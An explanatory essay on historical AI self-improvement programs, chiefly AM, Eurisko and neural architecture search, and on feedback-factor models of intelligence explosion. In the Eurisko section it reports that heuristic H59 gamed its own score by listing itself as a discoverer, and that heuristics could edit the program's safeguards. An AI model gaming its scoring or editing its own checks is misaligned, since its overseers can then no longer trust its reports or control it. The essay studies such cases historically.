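# Past AI self-improvement programs that yielded ordinary rather than accelerating gains

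## What it means for AI to improve AI, and what acceleration would look like

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. However clever the first machine is, this leaves open what a system would have to do for its improvements to compound.

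Recursive self-improvement usually means a process in which an AI system improves AI, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), points out that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover most of human history. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, reserves the term for full automation with no human intervention. The definition above falls between these two. Since the 1970s researchers have built many systems that meet its first condition, that an AI system improves AI, and these systems gave useful gains. Until 2025 none of them produced a visible break in the pace of AI progress.

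### What there is to improve

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The optimizer is the rule that determines the direction and size of each adjustment from the errors so far. The architecture is the network's layout, meaning how many layers it has, what each layer calculates and how they connect. A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the typical size of an adjustment, that someone has to choose before training because training does not set it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

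A program can work on any of these. It needs a search space, the set of candidate designs it may try, which people usually fix in advance. It also needs an evaluator, the test or score that accepts or rejects a candidate. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, arguing that "better" means nothing without one. Nearly all of the 1,250 recent papers they surveyed study improvement that people still audit, mostly against a fixed outside evaluator. Systems that also rewrite their own criteria are rare.

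Progress across the field is measured as algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computation needed to match a landmark 2012 image-recognition network has since fallen by a factor of about three per year. It attributes most of this fall to the accumulation of many small changes, and less of it to breakthroughs. A program that finds a 2% saving may therefore be one of the small changes that make up the trend, and we shouldn't expect it to visibly accelerate that trend.

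### Level gain, faster trend, feedback regime

Suppose that efficiency triples every year without any help from AI. Help could then take one of three forms.

Suppose efficiency normally triples every year. A level gain is a one-off improvement that leaves the later rate of progress unchanged. If a program raises efficiency by 20% in its first year and finds nothing afterwards, the field stays 20% ahead of where it would have been, a lead of about two months. A faster trend is a lasting rise to a new, steady rate, such as efficiency quadrupling every year. In a feedback regime, the rate keeps rising because each improvement speeds up the next, so efficiency might grow fourfold in the first year, fivefold in the second and sixfold in the third.

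| End of year | No help | Level gain | Faster trend | Feedback regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 10.8 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 27 | 32.4 | 64 | 120 |
| 4 | 81 | 97.2 | 256 | 840 |

After one year, the faster trend and the feedback regime are identical and the level gain is not far behind, so only a series of measurements can distinguish them.

A lasting increase in the rate of progress is also harder to achieve than it looks. In the growth model that Cunningham and colleagues use, ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so steady progress requires research effort that keeps growing. The long-run rate of progress depends on how fast effort grows and hardly at all on how large it is. A tool that doubles everyone's output once therefore speeds up progress only for a while. With their estimate of the returns to research, efficiency ends up roughly twice as high as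 it would otherwise have been, which is seven or eight months of progress when efficiency triples yearly.

### The feedback factor

Whether improvements compound comes down to one number, the feedback factor *f*: the further improvement that one unit of improvement in the improver brings about in the next round. (A unit here is a proportional step, say 1%.) One unit brings *f* more in the next round. That *f* brings *f* times *f* in the round after, then *f*³, and so on. The total is

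1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1/(1 − *f*), as long as *f* is below 1.

Suppose the first round of improvement adds one unit and each later round adds *f* times as much as the one before. If *f* = 0.1, the total is 1.11, so feedback adds about a tenth to the original gain and quickly dies out. If *f* = 0.5, the total is 2, and the first five rounds contribute 1.94 of it. If *f* = 1, every round adds one unit, so the total grows without limit, reaching ten after ten rounds and a thousand after a thousand. This corresponds to the faster trend. Any *f* below 1 gives a level gain, though possibly a large one. Above 1, each round adds more than the last, which is the feedback regime.

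Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. A machine that can design a better machine has an *f* above zero, but an explosion needs an *f* above one. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop can stop the process even after machines take over the research entirely. Yudkowsky (2013) had already framed the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

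*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a quantity closely related to *f* and modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the boost that a more capable system could give to research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives review, experiments and integration into the successor system, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If a step forward in capability could raise research productivity by 2%, half of that survives, and the same step makes the next one 2% harder to find, the result is 0.5 and the gains die out.

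At least in the simplest version of the model, more money or computing power speeds up progress without changing Burtsev's ratio, so rapid progress is poor evidence of compounding. A system can also cross the threshold without anyone noticing. After five rounds, feedback factors of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give totals of 4.1, 5 and 6.1, which are too close for any benchmark to distinguish reliably. After fifty rounds, the totals are about 10, 50 and 1,164.

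Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points Claude had gained since early 2025, that is about 9% a point. Dividing 9 by 15 gives an *f* of roughly 0.6. At that value, one unit of improvement grows to two and a half in total and then the gains stop. I would treat this figure with caution, as they do. They think the fourfold claim is too high, which would make the true *f* lower. They also think the return per point has been rising, so the current *f* could well be higher than this average over more than a year.

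The feedback factor also leaves out how long each round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a toy model, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which AI researchers run on computers and their work doubles the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times sum to four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed. Ord shows that this result depends entirely on the rounds shrinking towards zero. If rounds have some minimum length, for example because a new model has to train or a chip factory has to retool, growth can still outrun any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in finite time. Some of the feedback loops that matter for AI take months or years.

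### The automated share

A second limit applies to a single round. Let the automated share *s* be the fraction of the work of AI research that a system takes over, and suppose the system does that part *k* times faster. The whole then speeds up by

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If a program takes over 10% of a 100-day project and does that work ten times faster, ten days become one, the project takes 91 days, and research runs about 1.1 times as fast. If it takes over 90%, ninety days become nine, the project takes 19 days, and the speed-up is about 5.3. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. At a 10% share, even an infinitely fast program would only bring the speed-up to 1.11, so making a narrow tool faster has almost no further effect on overall speed. Widening its share helps much more. At the same tenfold speed, going from 10% to 50% raises the speed-up from 1.1 to 1.8, and going from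 50% to 90% raises it to 5.3.

A small study cited in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, gives a sense of how big a 10% share of AI research is. The study split the research into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. A program that tunes hyperparameters does only part of the designing and running of experiments. The share of research that AI does, *s*, can also change. Some of the workshop's participants expected it to rise with each generation of models until few tasks remained for people. Others expected research to keep producing new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, which would lower *s* as fast as better models raised it.

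The share of research that is automated is separate from the feedback factor. Feedback occurs when a system's improvements raise *s* or *k* for the next round. A system that automated 90% of research overnight and never changed again would make research 5.3 times faster but produce no feedback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) distinguishes an explosion by this kind of feedback, in which each software advance speeds up a larger part of the research pipeline.

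In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out what this requires when hardware and human staff stay fixed. If AI labour only becomes more efficient to run, *k* grows without end, but the tasks left to people cap the speed-up. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, *s* grows, but the same hardware has to cover more work and *k* falls. Both therefore have to improve fast enough, which Tadepalli expresses as a rate of return above 1 for each. Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 on widening the share of tasks and 1.07 on efficiency, with a range for the latter from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulated draws. The model leaves out the computing power used by experiments, which may be the tightest constraint. These results do not really conflict with the *f* of 0.6 above, which describes the loop at its recent strength,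 whereas Tadepalli extrapolates from recent rates of progress.

### Forecasting from the record

Both of these calculations take the inside view, which forecasts a case from a model of how it works. The outside view forecasts a case from the record of a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster chooses as similar. The inside view of self-improving AI depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, so the record is useful. But people dispute whether attempts that never closed the self-improvement loop are good evidence about one that does.

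The earliest of these programs were AM, which worked from a fixed set of hand-written rules of thumb in the 1970s, and its successor Eurisko, which could write new ones. Neural architecture search followed, in which software proposes and tests network designs, along with AutoML, which automates tuning and was later used to search for whole learning algorithms. Learned optimizers replace the hand-written update rule with one produced by training. Other systems lay out computer chips or speed up the code that training runs on. The most recent are agents that rewrite their own source code, using language models that act in steps with the help of tools.

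These programs are grouped together because each took over work on AI that people had been doing, and because their builders published enough for others to follow the mechanism and check the size of the gain. Between them they cover most of the places where a self-improvement loop could start: the search rules, the architecture, the hyperparameters, the optimizer, the hardware and the agent's own program. They are also the famous cases, which lean towards programs that worked, so the lack of acceleration among them is not the result of picking failures. Whether the improver itself got better is a stricter test than the size of the gain.

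These earlier programs can be compared with Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. A doubled rate over a single year is equally consistent with a faster but steady trend and with the start of a feedback loop.

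## AM and Eurisko: programs that wrote their own rules of thumb

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, completed AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It made up definitions, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures about how they were related, but it proved nothing and had no particular problem to solve. Its rules never changed, and Lenat came to believe this was why it stopped producing new results. He spent the next several years on a successor, Eurisko, which could also change its own rules. Eurisko was therefore an early attempt at recursive self-improvement, and people still cite it in debates about an intelligence explosion.

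### How AM found the prime numbers

AM started with 115 concepts, mostly sets, relations and simple data structures. Each was a record with 25 fields, such as a definition, known examples, generalisations and a score for its worth. The definition was a short program in Lisp, a language in which a program is itself a list, so other programs can easily take it apart and alter it. For example, the definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in that program gave the definition of a list of lists, a sensible concept that AM could then investigate.

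Lenat did not want AM to try edits like this blindly, so he gave it about 250 rules of thumb, which he called heuristics. Each had the form "if this is the case, try that". One was to try a looser version of any test that failed ten times as often as it succeeded. Another was to define the overlap between two concepts as something new to study when some but not most examples of one were also examples of the other. Heuristics also added tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, to an agenda, along with reasons for doing them. AM ranked the tasks by the strength of their reasons, ran the heuristics that applied to the top one, and went back to the agenda.

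*AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes how AM got from sets to numbers. The program compared random pairs of objects and found that hardly any were equal, so it loosened the definition of equality. One result was "has the same length as". *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) explains the next step, which used an operation called CANONIZE. This took a strict test (equality) and a loose one (same length) and looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two that passed the loose test would then pass the strict one. Replacing every element with the symbol T works, because any list of three things becomes T T T. These strings of Ts behave like the whole numbers, and Lenat renamed the concept "Numbers".

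Once AM had defined multiplication and divisors, a rule about extreme cases led it to numbers with very few divisors. It found no number with zero divisors, one number (1) with one, 24 numbers with exactly two, and 11 with exactly three, all 11 being perfect squares. The user renamed the numbers with two divisors "Primes". AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is known as Goldbach's conjecture.

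Within a couple of hours AM had defined about 300 new concepts, half of them already well known in mathematics. Then its yield fell. It never mastered remainders or exponents, and it never came close to fractions. Lenat explained that the new concepts had moved further and further from the ones he had written the heuristics for. When AM reached numbers, it had almost no heuristics specific to them, and it could not write any.

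### Making the heuristics editable

The remedy looked easy because AM already had general rules for creating and judging concepts. If Lenat turned each heuristic into a concept, the same rules could work on the heuristics. In 1979 he described this recoding as the only real change from AM to Eurisko. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) also revised his account of how discovery works. The learner still gathers examples, looks for patterns, tests hypotheses and defines new terms, but now it must also occasionally write new heuristics, using hindsight, and more rarely change the notation in which it stores its knowledge.

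Eurisko's records were called units, and their fields were called slots. War-game weapons, mathematical operations and heuristics were all units, and so was each type of slot. A heuristic had separate slots for a quick check of whether it might be relevant, a slower check to confirm that it was, and each kind of action it could take, such as printing a message or proposing a conjecture. Every unit had a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful it had been to the program.

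Eurisko ran as three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory, the middle one chose a task from that topic's agenda, and the inner one chose a heuristic. Each loop executed its choice, then ran a post-mortem that recorded the time taken and the results. If a task failed, the post-mortem could return it to the agenda with new tasks that might allow it to succeed next time. These records gave Eurisko data about its own heuristics.

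Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives an example of the program writing its own heuristics. A heuristic called H12 had a long run of successes, and Eurisko had a general rule to try broadening anything that had worked so often. H12's quick relevance check was a series of conditions joined by AND, so Eurisko made a copy with OR in place of AND. The copy passed the quick check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a condition, another banned broadening a relevance check, and a third banned changing the main connective in a slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so the program gave each only some chance of taking effect and tracked how well each one did. The ban on replacing AND with OR became permanent, along with a variant of the ban on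 broadening relevance checks.

This is a complete round of recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. A failure in the search for heuristics produced a heuristic that made later searches less wasteful. The feedback factor was above zero here, but its size is unknown because Lenat published no comparison of Eurisko's productivity with and without the heuristics it had written.

### The Traveller fleet

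Eurisko's best-known result came from the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, in which each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fought. Most battles involved little tactical skill, so the better design usually won. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which gives something like 10⁵⁰ designs, and a fleet could have a hundred ships.

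Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and wrote three heuristics for managing simulations. He supplied a respectable starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for rules that would explain why the winner won. If several candidate rules remained, it designed fleets that fit one but not the others and simulated battles between them. Its early changes were random, but later ones followed the rules that had survived, such as that more armour and more ships were better. The journalist George Johnson counted some 10,000 battles. Lenat reported 1,300 hours of computing time, which works out to about eight minutes a battle.

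The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the twenty or so enemy ships each had one huge gun, so they could sink only about 15 of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange, while losing about five of their own. That left 81 ships against 15. After the second exchange it was 70 against 11, and two exchanges later 46 against 1. Eurisko won the 1981 tournament, though nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, but Eurisko designed a fleet of fast ships with no armour and won again in 1982.

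Some of Eurisko's strangest ideas came from accidents. In one simulation, the losing side's only survivor was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it, so Eurisko made a rule to include one such ship in every fleet. In the 1981 final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if Eurisko's side were losing, it could leave this ship in front, withdraw and repair the rest, and effectively restart the battle. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

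About every 12 hours of machine time, or roughly a hundred times over the whole run, Lenat went through Eurisko's results, deleted heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. He wrote that the program came up with all the novel designs, while he caught errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of its time. The 40% is a judgement about credit and doesn't measure how much of the work was automated, but it shows that people were regularly involved in evaluating the results.

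Eurisko mostly found loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so that 82 people became 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and crewed them with 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat said that little of this would apply to a real navy. He also pointed out that a program that learns from a simulator can't get beyond the knowledge built into it, so one given a simulator of Newtonian physics might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

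Many of Eurisko's specific design rules from the 1981 contest were illegal or useless in 1982, but most of the general ones still held. One was to choose values close to, but not quite at, the extreme, which Eurisko used to quickly design a ship with almost no defences that proved decisive in the 1982 final. The rules carried over within the same game, but they did not speed up the rest of Eurisko's work.

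### Mathematics, chips and its own code

In elementary mathematics, Eurisko began with about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics. Lenat, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had condensed most of what AM's 243 heuristics did into those 50 by hand. After about 500 hours, Eurisko had considered a thousand more concepts, of which 200 were interesting, both by its own scoring and by later human inspection. These included 11 useful heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot. It spent about a quarter of its time trying to produce heuristics and slots. If that held throughout the 500 hours, each useful one took about seven hours on average.

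One of Eurisko's new heuristics was to look for a fast algorithm for any inverse function it would use even once. This heuristic came from observing that multiplying numbers was quick and factorising them was slow. Lenat remarked that Eurisko would have run better if it had had this heuristic from the start. But Eurisko never found a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that this was because great minds had already thoroughly explored these fields and because he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

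Eurisko did better in chip design, a newer field, but it explored three-dimensional circuits for about ten times as long as it had spent on fleets, and about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Rules favouring symmetry led to a compact device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at once. As with the fleets, a person guided the search. Eurisko had started by simulating electric charges moving through semiconductor material, and quickly rediscovered standard components such as the transistor. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor working with Lenat, decided this level was too low and moved the search up to the paths that current follows.

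Lenat also gave Eurisko units for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of its own functions, so that it could work on its own code. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object in memory, and a more thorough test, EQUAL, for whether their contents match. Eurisko added an EQ test to the front of EQUAL, which made EQUAL faster. The speedup surprised Lenat and revealed a flaw in that version of Lisp, which was then fixed. Eurisko then swapped the two tests in its own code. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced bugs, but a few made Eurisko faster.

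The most ambitious idea was to let Eurisko rewrite its own control loops, which Lenat had stored as units for this purpose. He reported that its attempts "always resulted in bugs" and blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Storing the loops as units still let Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect when it was stuck, but the program never improved the loops, which had more influence over the rest of the system than any other part.

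Two other bugs came from the heuristics. One of the first that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a score of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat couldn't see why it was so good, but eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is an early example of what researchers now call reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting the scoring rule. Safeguards didn't help, because the heuristics could edit any code, including the safeguards. Lenat finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program couldn't edit. The other bug was a heuristic that proposed deleting all machine-written heuristics. It happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem.

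### Why the mutations stopped working

Editing worked well on AM's early concepts because their definitions were short. A couple of lines of Lisp can express a simple mathematical idea, and changing one word often gives another idea of about the same quality. As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, the definitions grew to half a page. Most changes to a program that long break it or do nothing useful, so a smaller share of edits produced something worthwhile.

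Heuristics were worse from the start. In the first attempts, each had one block of Lisp for its conditions and another for its actions, many of them over a page long. Lenat applied the old editing operations to them and, in his words, "time after time, the results were terrible". Lenat and Brown acknowledge in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that learning new heuristics was much harder than they had first realised.

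Lenat and his colleagues solved this by redesigning the notation. They looked for code that many heuristics shared and gave it its own slot. For example, many heuristics printed a message at the end, so the team created a slot for final messages and moved the printing commands there. After many such changes, the average block had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and edits started producing useful heuristics again. Each slot now held one kind of thing in a predictable format, so an edit usually replaced something with another thing of the same kind.

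People did most of this redesign over about six years, and it seems to have mattered more than any heuristic Eurisko wrote. Eurisko did begin to define slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics. For instance, when the list of parts in its chip designs became unwieldy, it split the list into gates, wires and several types of region. Lenat thought this might be one of the most important things Eurisko could do in the long run, but said it happened rarely. The big gains came from better notations, and Eurisko had little ability to find them, though it could search within an existing notation well.

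Lenat listed the conditions that favour a program like Eurisko. The field should be largely unexplored, the program should be able to run its own experiments, there should be too many possibilities for a person to search, and the notation should suit the subject. Traveller and chip design fitted the list best and were Eurisko's biggest successes. Lenat admitted that the argument was circular, since he had derived the conditions from those same experiences.

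### What had AM shown?

Almost everything people knew about AM came from Lenat's own descriptions. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider problem in AI research, in which people built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them and so left others little to build on. They wrote that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were "somewhat obscure".

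Lenat conceded much of this. His thesis had listed 243 heuristics, but in the code he had often merged several into one, which left about 150, some of them very large. He maintained that the control structure was exactly as described, and he agreed with the call for better reporting. The merging makes it harder to know how much of AM's success came from general rules and how much from the details of a few big pieces of code.

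In a paper printed immediately after Ritchie and Hanna's in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*, Lenat and Brown gave a new explanation of why AM had worked. Lenat had originally credited the heuristics, but he and Brown now credited the close fit between Lisp and mathematics, which meant that small changes to a program tended to produce meaningful changes to a concept.

Haase tested these ideas by building his own program, Cyrano. An early version that copied most of Eurisko's design reproduced about half of AM's reported performance, which is decent evidence that AM's results were real. Haase considered Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. He pointed out that multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting concepts and the idea of divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would have found both, but it would not have identified them as interesting. AM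 needed the other concepts it had defined along the way to do that.

Haase (1987) argued in *Discovery Systems* that discovery continues only as long as each new concept can serve as raw material for the next. The rule that defined overlaps between concepts met this condition, because an overlap is itself a concept and can overlap with others. CANONIZE, which had produced the numbers, did not. It could recognise only a handful of simple patterns in lists, such as lists that differ in the order of their elements, and the numbers had no such patterns. AM used CANONIZE only once, for the program's most important step. In terms of the feedback factor, CANONIZE made a very large first contribution but added nothing to its own next round.

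In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) complained that more than ten years after AM nobody knew why it had worked. Lenat had by then given a third explanation, that AM and Eurisko lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and nobody had tested any of the three experimentally. Dietterich suspected that AM's operations happened to generate a space full of interesting concepts, so that even a brute-force search would have done reasonably well. As evidence he cited a program by Wei-Min Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. It used no heuristics, but applied a set of operations exhaustively and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more.

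One of Lenat's experiments, however, offers slight evidence that AM's ranking of tasks was useful. When AM alternated between its top-ranked task and one chosen at random, it ran about half as fast, as one would expect if the random tasks achieved almost nothing. This doesn't show that a systematic search would have failed, since picking tasks at random is a weaker method than trying everything in order.

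### Cyc and the recovered code

Lenat acted on his third explanation. In a 1987 paper that Dietterich quotes, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that the real limit was "the need to have a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine". Lenat had started work in 1984 on Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that people would enter by hand. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, he called the lack of such a database the main bottleneck to machines acquiring knowledge automatically. By the time Lenat published *CYC* in 1995, the project had taken a person-century of work and contained about a million hand-written statements. Lenat had originally intended Cyc to assist Eurisko, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a web page by a programmer known as White_Flame, but in practice Cyc replaced a program meant to improve itself with a very large amount of human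 labour.

For decades almost nobody could check what Eurisko had done. Lenat had shared AM freely at Stanford but guarded Eurisko's code, and he later said he had kept no copy of either. He died in 2023. That November, White_Flame noticed that Lenat's thesis named the files containing AM, searched for those names, and found the files in SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's public archive of old Stanford files. Eurisko and files related to Traveller were there too, but they had been behind a password until Lenat's death.

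A user called seveno4 has since got Eurisko running on a modern version of its original Lisp system, in a public copy of the code titled *EURISKO*. White_Flame reports that this took almost no changes, which suggests that the recovered code is close to complete. Neither reports a new fleet, circuit or heuristic, so the runs have confirmed that the program works but have not yet reproduced its discoveries. Repeating the Traveller result would also require someone to go through the heuristics every 12 hours, as Lenat did. A simpler experiment, now possible, is to run Eurisko on the same task with and without the heuristics it wrote, and measure how much they help it find further heuristics.

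## Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search software proposes layouts for neural networks, tests them and uses the results to propose better ones. AM and Eurisko followed much the same cycle, but they scored many of their own ideas. Architecture search uses a stricter test, the trained network's accuracy on images not used in training.

By 2016 image recognition had advanced through a series of hand-designed architectures, each of which took experts a lot of trial and error to develop. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network to design others. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of about a thousand papers, credits their result with starting the field's modern revival.

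### How the controller learned

A list of choices can describe a network's layout. For a convolutional network, which recognises images by sliding small filters across them, the list gives the height, width and number of filters in each layer, in order. Zoph and Le trained a controller to write such lists. The controller was an LSTM, a network that produces a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. At each step it gave every option a probability (for filter height, the options were 1, 3, 5 and 7) and drew one at random according to those probabilities.

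The program then built the network the list described and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. It trained the network on 45,000 of the training images and measured accuracy on the other 5,000. The controller's reward was the cube of that accuracy, which exaggerates small differences between good networks. For example, raising accuracy from 94% to 95% raises the reward by 2.7 percentage points.

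To learn from these rewards, the controller used a rule known as REINFORCE. After a batch of *m* candidates, its parameters θ move in the direction

(1/*m*) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(*a*ₜ) × (*R*ₖ − *b*),

where *a*ₜ is the choice at position *t* in candidate *k*'s list, P(*a*ₜ) is the probability that the controller gave it in light of the earlier choices, *R*ₖ is the candidate's reward and *b* is a running average of past rewards. The gradient ∇θ log P(*a*ₜ) points in the direction that makes the choice more likely. If a candidate beats the average, *R*ₖ − *b* is positive and every choice on its list becomes more likely. If it falls short, they all become less likely. The rule can't tell which choice on a list helped, so good choices only stand out after many candidates.

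Zoph and Le trained 12,800 architectures, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs. In the first search, the controller chose only the filters and the connections between layers, and the best network had a test error of 5.50%. When the controller also had to choose strides (how far the filter moves at each step), the search space grew and the error rose slightly to 6.01%. For the third search, they helped the controller by allowing pooling, which shrinks the image, at two fixed positions and by having it design 13 blocks of three layers instead of 39 separate layers. The error fell to 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered it to 3.65%.

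The closest human design, a version of DenseNet, had an error rate of 3.74% and ran slightly slower. A newer DenseNet had already reached 3.46%, though it used a technique that the search space did not include. The search had roughly matched the best human designs on this benchmark, with a good deal of human help.

A second search designed a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that reads text word by word. The test was the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text for evaluating language models. The controller could try 15,000 of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. The best one cut perplexity from the previous record of 66.0 to 62.4. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) This cell also beat the LSTM, the design used in the controller.

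### From 22,400 GPU-days to half a day

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) report in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* that the original search took 28 days. On 800 GPUs that is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU. The 2023 survey gives two weeks, which would halve the total. Either way, few laboratories could afford it, and most of the computation went into training every candidate from scratch to get one accuracy score.

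Good hand-designed networks repeat the same few motifs, so Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues narrowed the search by having the controller design just two small cells, one that keeps the image at its current size and one that halves it. People fixed the overall plan of the network and decided how many copies of each cell to stack. The controller picked from 13 operations already common in the literature. A search on CIFAR-10 took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days.

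Stacking more copies of the cells produced a network for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with a thousand classes. This network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of the test images correctly, 1.2 points above the best published human design. An unpublished human design had reached the same accuracy, but NASNet needed 44% less arithmetic per image.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with evolution and kept the same search space. They started with 100 random architectures. At each step the program drew 25 of them at random, copied the most accurate one with a single random change, trained the copy, added it to the population and deleted the oldest member. Training is noisy, so if the program had deleted the worst member instead, an architecture that did well once by luck would stay and keep being copied.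 Because the oldest is deleted, a design survives only if its descendants also train well.

"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, running each five times with 20,000 architectures per run and the same training code. Each run used 450 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. Evolution improved faster at first and reached about the same final accuracy as reinforcement learning, with networks that needed less computation to run. Both beat random search. A very large version of the evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, set an ImageNet accuracy record of 83.9%, but at NASNet's size its accuracy differed from NASNet's by only 0.1 points.

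The largest reduction in computation came from not retraining candidates. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, built one large network that contained every candidate as a subnetwork. Two candidates that used a 3×3 filter at the same place shared its parameters. Their program, ENAS, alternated between training the shared parameters on randomly drawn candidates and training the controller, with candidates scored using the current shared parameters. A search took one GPU less than half a day. But sharing made the scores less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance, because its parameters also have to suit the others.

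DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, introduced a few months later, had no controller. Earlier methods chose one operation for each connection in a cell and then measured the result. DARTS runs all the candidate operations on each connection at once and adds up their outputs, giving operation *o* the weight

exp(α_*o*) / Σ exp(α),

where α_*o* is a score for that operation and the sum runs over all the candidates. If three operations have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output changes smoothly with the scores, so the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains a network can also tune its layout. One step changes the scores to reduce the error on held-out images, and the next changes the network's parameters to reduce the error on the training images. At the end DARTS keeps the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

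When Liu and colleagues fitted the scores to the same images as the parameters, rather than to held-out images, the error rose from 2.76% to at least 3.56%, which was worse than random search.

The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10, with and without cutout, a training trick that blanks out a random square of each image.

| Search | Method | GPU-days | Error | Error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
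| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning, whole network | 22,400 | 3.65% | – |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning, cells | 2,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution, cells | 3,150 | 3.34% | 3.12% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared parameters | 0.45 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradual adjustment of a mixture | 4 | – | 2.76% |
| Random search | Best of 24 | 4 | – | 3.29% |

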